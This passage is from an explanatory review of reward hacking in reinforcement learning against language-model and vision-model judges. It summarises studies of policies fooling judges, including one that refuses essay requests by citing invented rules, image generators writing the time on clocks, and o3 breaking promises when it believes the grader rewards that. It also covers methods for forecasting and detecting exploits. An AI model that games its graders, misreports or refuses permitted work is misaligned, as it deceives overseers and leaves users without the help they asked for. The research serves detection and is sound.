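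The test is also weak because a model that rewrites an answer may correct it, and Su doesn't report whether the rewritten responses contained the reference answer more often. When a different OpenAI model did the rewriting, the untrained model's score rose further, to 20.0%. The comparison with the reference answers is better evidence that the policy's gain was false, but it doesn't show whether the judge responded to the headers, the invented background or both.

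Su later replaced the judge's long prompt, which contained many worked examples, with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The exploit has not reappeared. This is only weak evidence that the shorter prompt is safer, because the exploit had appeared in one run out of 16 and Su changed the judge's sampling temperature at the same time as the prompt.

### Judges that reason before scoring

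Perhaps these judges failed because they scored responses too quickly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning before scoring are safer to train against. Their tasks were general requests with no reference answer, so they adapted the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which one model's scores are treated as the true measure of quality.

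The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some small judges gave a score directly, while others first wrote out reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO, using the small judges' scores as rewards. During training, the gold judge also scored the policies on 1,000 separate prompts, but these scores were not used as rewards.

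Every judge that scored directly led to over-optimisation. Most policies reached the maximum reward of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, so by the usual test reasoning had prevented over-optimisation.

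The researchers then read the outputs and found that a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for an essay on habits worth changing, it refused, cited an invented rule that banned such essays, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, even after the researchers added instructions aimed at this pattern.

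The small judges' accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict any of this. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores after training |
|---|---:|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores directly with a rubric from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
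| 8B, reasons without having imitated the gold judge | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Reasoning alone made little difference. Policies got high gold scores only when the small judge had learned from long reasoning by the gold judge. Judges that imitated brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to much worse reward hacking than judges whose reasoning averaged 982. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for a strong result. A less favourable reading is that the small judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so whatever fooled one also fooled the other. The invented rules support this reading, at least for the policy that used them.

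The exploit also worked on a judge that had no role in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a system's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies built on the other two base models did worse.

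Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy against a reasoning judge that made pairwise choices. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again close to o3. It added made-up requirements to the user's request that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark down the competing response for ignoring them.

GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake to the gold judge, even though its instructions, prompts and scoring method were different, which is a reason for caution about reference judges. A person who read a few of the responses would have noticed the problem. Both models come from OpenAI, and the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have avoided the mistake.

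### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

In all four cases, training could have produced the exploit simply by reinforcing whatever scored well, and there is no evidence that the policy represented a judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues study models that do represent one. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (their term for whatever scores it) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

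Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. The OpenAI post that accompanies the paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests. This is reward hacking, but it may be a habit that involves no beliefs about grading. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. If it comes to believe otherwise, it may change its behaviour without any further reward training.

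To detect reward-seeking, the researchers change a model's beliefs and watch what it does. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world. In this world the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the measure is:

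grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the leadership's preference had more influence.

The opposing preference helps distinguish a model trying to please its grader from one trying to please its users. In early experiments with only one stated preference, models inferred that other people wanted the same thing, so the two could look alike. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because models may recognise the statement as a test.

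Højmark and colleagues applied the measure to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The other parties' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little.

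They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it later turned out to need to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
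|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed its behaviour. Believing the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

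To test whether the measure picks out the grader's influence, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right target, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training. They also caution that the o3 results come from a single run, and that a small gap on a new model could mean either that the model does little reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

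Reward hacking may still encourage reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. The documents did not mention the exploits these models had learned, so the change went beyond a habit of editing test files. The reward in that training came from unit tests, and the study doesn't establish whether exploiting a language-model judge has the same effect.

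## How have image generators fooled their judges?

Image generators have earned high scores by producing oversaturated colours and deformed objects and, in one case, by writing the requested time on a clock face instead of setting the hands. Some judges generally gave striking pictures higher scores, while others missed defects a person would notice. A few were asked an ambiguous question and gave a defensible answer.

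Most of the judges in the previous section could compare the response with a correct answer, but a picture rarely has one. A photograph of a cow can show any breed, field or weather, so a judge that scores one kind of picture higher can pull the policy towards it without any single output being wrong. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO for image generation describes outputs converging on whichever styles, compositions or colours the reward model scores highly.

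Defects in pictures are also local. A fifth leg on a cow ruins the cow but takes up little of the image, so it may barely change the score when a judge rates the whole picture with one number. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text and often serve as judges, are especially weak on geometry. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that many of them tend to read a clock as "10:10", whatever time it shows. The likely cause is their training data, since clocks in advertisements usually show 10:10.

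### Aesthetic and prompt-matching rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator, DeepSeek's open model Janus-Pro, on different rewards and compared the results. They used versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters and tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps.

HPS (Human Preference Score) is a reward from a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Training an image generator on it raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Soon after step 1,200, the scores began to collapse. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated colours.

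Two other rewards measured whether the picture matched the prompt. Grounding DINO is an object detector, used here to detect the requested objects, and ORM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge the match. Training on either raised both kinds of matching score but lowered the scores for aesthetics and image quality. The pictures became simple scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. This looks like omission, because an interesting background doesn't raise a detector's score.

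The saturated colours, by contrast, reflect the judge's preferences. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a similar problem with HPSv3, a later model in the same series. Training against it led to attractive pictures centred on people that missed details of the prompt. The try-on policy that Ikezogwo and colleagues trained by direct scoring also drifted towards saturated colours, smoothed textures and altered backgrounds.

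Automated judges differ in the styles they reward, however. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training on an aesthetic reward shifted a model from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) found the opposite drift, towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. It also found that some reward models encouraged unrequested, garbled text.

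### Flawed pictures that score as well as clean ones

The generator produced structural artifacts under every reward that Hong and colleagues tried, including a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Its images included tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, people with duplicate limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether the rewards could detect such defects, the researchers collected 202 pairs of generated pictures. The pictures in each pair came from the same prompt, and human annotators had judged one clean and the other flawed. The table shows which picture each reward model scored higher. The last row is the researchers' own reward, described below.

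| Reward model | What it scores | Clean higher | Tie | Flawed higher |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | Aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO | Requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | Match with prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 |
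| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | Artifacts | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS and DeQA did about as well as chance. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score did worse, preferring the flawed picture in about 60% of pairs. If these pairs are typical of a generator's output, training on MANIQA or Aesthetic Score would encourage artifacts.

Grounding DINO and ORM seldom scored the flawed picture higher. Their main weakness was missing the flaws, since they gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs. A detector can give full marks to a bird with misshapen wings as long as it still recognises a bird. When these two models scored the pictures differently, they favoured the clean one 78% and 74% of the time, close to ArtifactReward's 80%.

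Ties may also explain why combining rewards helped only partly. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gave a clean picture and a flawed one the same score of 1.0, while HPS gave them 0.280 and 0.299. Adding the two scores still leaves the flawed picture ahead by 0.019. GRPO responds only to differences within a group, so the tied score does nothing to offset that lead.

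### A reward for pictures without artifacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" relative to "yes". The researchers tuned the prompt rather than retraining the model, and needed only about 200 labelled samples. An automatic procedure rewrote the prompt based on the pictures the model had misjudged and kept the versions that worked best. The paper describes no separate set of test pairs, so ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy may partly reflect tuning on the pictures used to test it.

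The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards and trained the generators again. GPT-4o scored the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge, such as that mooncakes are the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The table gives the scores for the 7-billion-parameter generator, which had 0.55 for both realism and aesthetics before training.

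| Original reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Realism improved in every case, most of all for HPS. Aesthetic scores usually fell, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour.

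By these scores, training on HPS made the larger generator's pictures less realistic than before. This is reward hacking even under the strict definition, which requires true performance to fall. But GPT-4o rated the smaller generator's pictures as more realistic after training, whichever reward was used, despite the artifacts. Either training brought some real improvement along with the deformed objects, or GPT-4o overlooked the deformities too.

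Only models, not people, scored the trained generators, which weakens the evidence for ArtifactReward. One vision-language model supplied the reward and another measured realism, so both may miss the same flaws. ArtifactReward also scored the flawed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained against it for longer might learn to exploit those errors.

### Slides with the wrong shape

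Slide layout is a good test of how well a judge detects visual defects, because a program can measure some of them directly. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that writes slides as web pages. They wrote programs to measure four defects: a shape other than the standard 16:9, too much empty space, colliding elements and an unbalanced layout. They then checked both the programs and GPT-5.2, which was given pictures of the slides, against defects labelled by trained annotators.

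GPT-5.2 accepted the shape of nearly every slide, including some that were almost square. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.24, compared with 0.58 for coin flips and 0.83 for the program. GPT-5.2 judged balance better, scoring 0.77 on a ranking measure where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.56 for shape. The program scored 0.83 for balance on the same measure.

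Pan and colleagues also trained the slide generator with GRPO on different rewards. GPT-5.2 would have cost too much as a training judge, so they used the smaller GPT-5-mini. It judged the finished slide in one run and the slide's code in another.

| Training reward | Slides within 5% of 16:9 | GPT-5-mini's score | Human score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 36% | 4.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5-mini, looking at the slide | 45% | 4.75 | 3.35 |
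| GPT-5-mini, reading the code | 64% | 4.64 | 3.31 |
| Computed measures | 75% | 4.73 | 3.44 |
| Computed measures, each normalised separately | 85% | 4.77 | 3.56 |

The computed rewards did better with human evaluators. The generator also learned more about shape when GPT-5-mini was given code rather than an image of the slide, which again suggests that GPT-5-mini's poor vision was the problem.

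GPT-5-mini scored slides from a model trained on its visual scores higher than slides from a model trained on basic computed measures, while people preferred the second set. Pan and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, but the evidence is thin. The two sets' scores from GPT-5-mini differ by only 0.025, and it gave higher scores to slides from the model trained on the best computed reward than to those from the visual-score model. People also rated the visual-score model's slides slightly higher than the untrained model's.

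A simpler explanation is that the judge provided too little information. In about 30% of groups, GPT-5-mini gave all eight slides the same score, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal. With the best computed reward, this happened in only 0.14% of groups. When a still smaller judge, GPT-5-nano, scored the finished slides, training made empty space, collisions and imbalance worse.

The policy also exploited the computed measures. It used layout settings that forced the page into the right shape or hid overflowing content, and it added textured backgrounds that the program did not count as empty space. Because the researchers knew exactly what each program measured, they could trace these exploits and fix the measurement. They removed the settings and background images before measuring, and blurred the remaining texture. Penalising the exploits had worked badly because the policy quickly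 abandoned whole types of layout where errors were likely.

The study also gives reason for caution about using GPT-5.2 as a reference judge. The model gave its own slides the highest average score of any system's, while human evaluators gave them the lowest.

### A clock with the time written on it

A judge can also accept a bad picture because its question can be read in more than one way. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) asked a generator for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45. The judge, a vision-language model called Skywork-VL Reward, was asked "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?", and the score depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". The resulting picture received a high score even though the hands were in the wrong position and "4:45" was written on the clock face.

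This happened during a search at generation time, not during training. The method develops several candidate pictures at once. At each stage it predicts the finished pictures and adjusts the candidates to raise the judge's score, and it periodically keeps only the highest-scoring ones. The generator's parameters never change, so it doesn't learn to repeat the exploit. But the search still favours whatever the judge overrates, as best-of-n sampling does.

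The main fault was in the question, since a clock with "4:45" written on it does in a sense show 4:45. The judge may also have misread the hands, because vision-language models are bad at reading clock hands. Drawing the hands correctly is also very hard for a generator. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested four generators, including one from the FLUX.1 family that Sabour and colleagues used. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time (one minute, for the minute hand). Most generators can write a few digits much more reliably.

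Sabour and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a longer question that described the requirement in detail and ruled out possible tricks. This worked when there were few tricks to exclude, but with four or more conditions it became brittle, and the search settled on pictures only slightly better than their close alternatives.

The other remedy was to split the question into simpler ones and add up the scores. For the clock, the judge answered separate questions about whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was on the 9, and whether the second hand was on the 12.

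This required several calls to the judge for each picture, but the researchers found it more robust, and it produced clocks with correctly set hands. Partial credit is a likely reason, since a picture with only the hour hand in the right place now scores better than one with neither hand right, and the search can improve one hand at a time. The new questions also ask about the hands instead of the time, which removes the ambiguity that let pictures with written digits score well. Sabour and colleagues give examples but no success rates for the two remedies, and they don't test whether the splitting or the new wording made the difference.

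A similar exploit has occurred in actual training. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes a generator trained to draw a requested number of animals, with LLaVA, an early vision-language model, as the judge. The generator learned to add text resembling the requested number to its images. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA accepted it. The request for six turtles was unambiguous, so the fault was in the judge, which relied on the caption instead of the number of turtles shown.

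### A red line meant to show thickness

An ambiguous instruction also affected training in *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025). The method asks a vision-language model a question about a picture, calculates how changing each of the generator's parameters would affect the answer, and updates the generator accordingly. This gives more detailed feedback than GRPO, which receives only a score.

To control the thickness of the lines in cartoons, the researchers drew a red line of the desired thickness at the bottom of each picture and asked the judge whether it represented the thickness of the lines in the drawing. Training could make the lines thicker or thinner, but in some cases it also turned them from black to red. Red lines do resemble the sample more closely, and the question included no instruction to ignore colour.

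The researchers also marked two points on a picture to specify which should be nearer the camera. The instruction did not make clear whether the points belonged to the subjects or to the scenery, and in one example the generator raised the ground sharply to meet the requirement. The researchers call such results "unintended but technically correct". A more accurate judge would not prevent them, because a correct answer could still reward the wrong picture.

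## Can an exploit be predicted or noticed during training?

Researchers who know which tricks a judge accepts can often predict which one a policy will exploit first, and an agent that reads training logs can tell fairly well when hacking started. But the predictions cover only known tricks, and confirming that a policy is hacking still requires an assessment from outside the training loop.

### Forecasting the first exploit

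A list of strings that fool a judge doesn't show which of them a policy will use. GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy happens to produce it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these conditions in a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the trick × judge's false-positive rate for the trick

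This is the expected number of worthless responses of one kind that the judge rewards per step at the start of training.

The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems, with 256 responses per step. They studied 14 kinds of trick, such as a lone curly bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They measured a judge's false-positive rate for each trick by submitting an example of it as the answer to 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 of the policy's responses before reinforcement learning to measure how often it used each trick.

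In one run, the two competing tricks for fooling the judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, were to credit the answer to an advanced algorithm and to claim that unstated theorems proved it.

| Trick | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advanced algorithm | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Unstated theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The first exposure is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61. The theorems fooled the judge more often, but the policy mentioned the algorithm nearly four times as often, so Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that it would exploit the algorithm first. Their earlier runs suggested that the number of steps before exploitation begins is roughly 280 divided by the exposure. For this run they predicted step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60.

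Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 they first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted that trick in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's frequency alone predicted it in 2. The judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. One judge classified 97.9% of ordinary responses correctly and the model it was built from 93.3%, but policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

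Lyu and colleagues tested the forecast on three judges they had set aside. With the first four judges, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 had taken hold. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of 9 runs with the new judges. The remaining run had an exposure of 2.74 but showed no exploitation. Exposure also correctly identified which trick came first in all five runs where exploitation occurred. One of the new judges was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Ikezogwo and colleagues used as a second reference judge for try-on pictures. It accepted the lone bracket on 85% of problems and almost none of the other tricks.

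### Where the forecast fell short

The policy rarely used any of these tricks on its own. Only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original model contained one, and a policy trained for 300 steps without special preparation exploited nothing. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy on examples of the tricks. Tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and only 3% to 4% in six later runs, where exposure still identified the first exploit every time. The experiments are good evidence about which available trick the policy will exploit, but weaker evidence about how tricks arise naturally.

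Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of those six runs, a second trick had replaced the first by the end, even though the second trick's initial exposure was below 1.5. This can happen because GRPO compares each output's reward with the mean of its group. Once the first trick fills most of a group, that mean approaches the judge's acceptance rate for the trick. If the judge accepts the first trick 69% of the time and another trick 86% of the time, the other trick now scores above average and spreads, provided the policy still produces it.

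Easy problems were another exception. Some tricks had exposures as high as 9.4 on them, yet policies never exploited any. The judges accepted about 20% of all responses to hard problems early in training, so an accepted trick stood out from its group and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted more than 60%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. (The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which may have contributed.)

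The same effect explains a failed forecast. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick by rule, to imitate a developer patching the judge, and predicted which trick would come first. They were right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the trick had almost no advantage. A revised score that subtracts the overall acceptance rate better separated exploited from unexploited tricks across the main runs, but it also did not predict which trick came first in this run.

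The audit needs much less computation than training. The 4,000 samples are about 5% of the responses in one run, and testing 14 tricks on 471 problems takes about 6,600 calls to each judge. However, the audit can only assess tricks that someone has already thought of. Low exposure is also less reassuring when the training run is long. A trick that is absent from all 4,000 samples could still have an exposure as high as 0.19. At that exposure, the trick would take hold after about 1,500 steps according to the timing formula, if the formula holds that far.

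EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate how often a model uses much rarer exploits in coding tasks. The researchers gave the model the opening words of reasoning that leads to an exploit, let it continue, and corrected for how unlikely it was to write those words on its own. Early in training, these estimates were between a few hundred and 100,000 times too low.

The method missed the early exploits because most of them looked accidental. At one early checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the reasoning in 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By a later checkpoint, this had fallen to 17% of 192. The trend in the estimates separated the exploits that became common from those that did not. But the test was easy, since it mostly compared a model fine-tuned on exploits with models fine-tuned on other data, and it involved no reinforcement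 learning.

A policy's initial hacking rate is less informative when training settings differ. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding tasks rewarded by tests rather than by a language-model judge. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Policies reached it sooner when training sampled more responses per prompt or put easy problems first.

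Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from ten runs of a small model and predicts when hacking will dominate in a larger one. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average over eight training set-ups, whereas estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and a single large run about 49, so the simulator saves compute when a developer wants to compare at least three set-ups.

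### Planting a bias to learn when hacking starts

Testing a method of detection is difficult with an ordinary judge, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against a rubric and a second checks only whether the response has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself:

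training reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The formula also shows why a rising reward curve alone is not evidence of progress. If the share of responses with the feature rises from zero to 60%, the average reward rises by 0.30 even if the rubric score stays the same. A policy whose rubric score improved by 0.30 would produce the same curve.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. For each task, they did four runs, each with a different planted bias: towards particular words or phrases, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They defined its onset as the first step at which the gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature, had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and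 used the most common onset step.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Date given by detection agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Health, warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Health, particular phrases | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
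| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

*Discoverability* is how soon a policy finds a bias. Policies found warm tone and particular words first, and self-praise last on both tasks. The researchers explain this order with the odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio just over 0.5, so it was more common in poor responses, and training on the rubric score initially discouraged it.

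The pattern is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and the odds ratio does not measure how often the feature occurs. That frequency matters a great deal in the account by Lyu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the feature's rarity explains why the two runs showed no hacking.

*Exploitability* is how fast the behaviour spreads once the policy has found the bias. The behaviour spread quickly in every case except the fixed format, which was also the hardest feature to produce. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A larger bonus made the behaviour start earlier but did not make it spread faster. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

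Hacking could leave the model worse than it was before training. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise.

### Dating the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find when the exploit began from the logs. It could read the prompts, responses, rubrics and training rewards, but not the separate rubric scores or the description of the bias. The agent compared early responses with late ones, looked for a pattern that had spread, and counted how often it occurred at different steps to narrow down when it began.

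The specialised agent's best version was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, in which the behaviour emerged gradually and the agent's date still fell within the range. Only two dates fell outside their ranges, by 5 and 6 steps. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs made total errors of 198 to 420 steps over the six runs, compared with 120 for the specialised agent. A simpler monitor, which judged three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed the hacking in three runs, and showing it the rewards did not help.

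The agent cost about 5 cents per run and the simple monitor about 0.3 cents, so both are cheap enough to use. But the agent read complete logs after training had finished, which is easier than raising an alarm while the behaviour is still rare. All six runs also contained hacking, so the test could not measure the rate of false alarms.

The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what it was. In the warm-tone run, for example, it attributed the change to padding with commentary. The planted biases also left visible traces in the wording or layout, while a policy that learned to write convincing but false arguments might leave none.

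### Checks against an outside judge

An outside judge can show whether quality is rising along with the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward was a fixed rule that mainly checked whether the model had answered or refused, not whether its answer was right. The outside judge was a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B.

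With the smallest model, the reward rose throughout training while average quality fell by about one point on a ten-point scale. The reference judge classified 42.6% of the final responses as hacked. In a separate test on charts, a reward for format alone rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value.

Yao and colleagues' main diagnostic, the *newly rewarded failure rate*, is the share of hacked responses among those that earn more reward than the starting model's response to the same question. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacked. If 60 responses earn more than before and 30 of those are hacked, the rate is 50%. This is higher than the overall 40%, so hacked responses are overrepresented among those that earn more. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in both their smallest and largest models.

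They conclude that training created new failures. The measure does not quite establish this, because it would also count cases where the starting model's response was already hacked and the trained model's response earns slightly more. Applying the same label to both responses would show which failures are new.

Calculating the rate requires reference answers, stored responses from the starting model, and a call to the reference judge for every response, or 320 calls per checkpoint on the researchers' main test set. A second set of calls, in which the judge scores the old and new responses together, reveals declines in individual responses that an average can hide. With a better reward that also compared responses with reference answers, the smallest model's average quality rose by 0.21 points, but 40% of its responses got worse.

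Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, also follows individual prompts, from one checkpoint to the next. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and most of them trained on the scores of a learned reward model. Two outside judges, one from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI, rated each response for helpfulness. The direction in which the training reward and Claude's rating moved determined the label:

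| Training reward | Claude's rating | Label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |

In the other 1,472 cases, at least one of the two did not change. In one case of reward hacking, an earlier reply about tax software named real products, but a later version recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which do not exist. The training reward rose, while Claude's rating fell from 6 to 2 and the other judge's fell from 7 to 4.

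The labels matter because the failures need different responses. A better judge might prevent reward hacking, but in a collapse the existing judge's scores already show the decline, so the optimisation is more likely to be at fault. Abahana separately records 75 prompt-level cases in which the two outside judges' scores move in opposite directions. It calls these "evaluator gaming", although disagreement alone doesn't show that the policy has exploited either judge.

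The counts in the table call for caution because they are nearly equal, as one would expect if the training reward and Claude's rating moved independently. Many of the labels may also reflect noise, since each judge rated each response only once and even a tiny movement counted. When Abahana ignored movements smaller than 0.2, the number of hacking cases fell from 127 to 86. Even so, the table is further evidence against relying on the reward curve, because when the training reward rose and Claude's rating changed, the rating fell more often than it rose.

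Averaging again hid some reward hacking. In 3 of 12 training set-ups, the average scores showed none between any two checkpoints, but the scores for individual prompts showed some.

With 64 prompts and two outside judges, this method takes 128 calls per checkpoint, and more if the panel is larger or each judge scores a response several times to reduce noise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses three judges from different model families. Extra judges are worth considering because a policy can fool a reference judge that played no part in its training, as the invented rules in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues showed. For the same reason, a rise in the outside score is a less reliable sign of improvement than a fall is of a problem.

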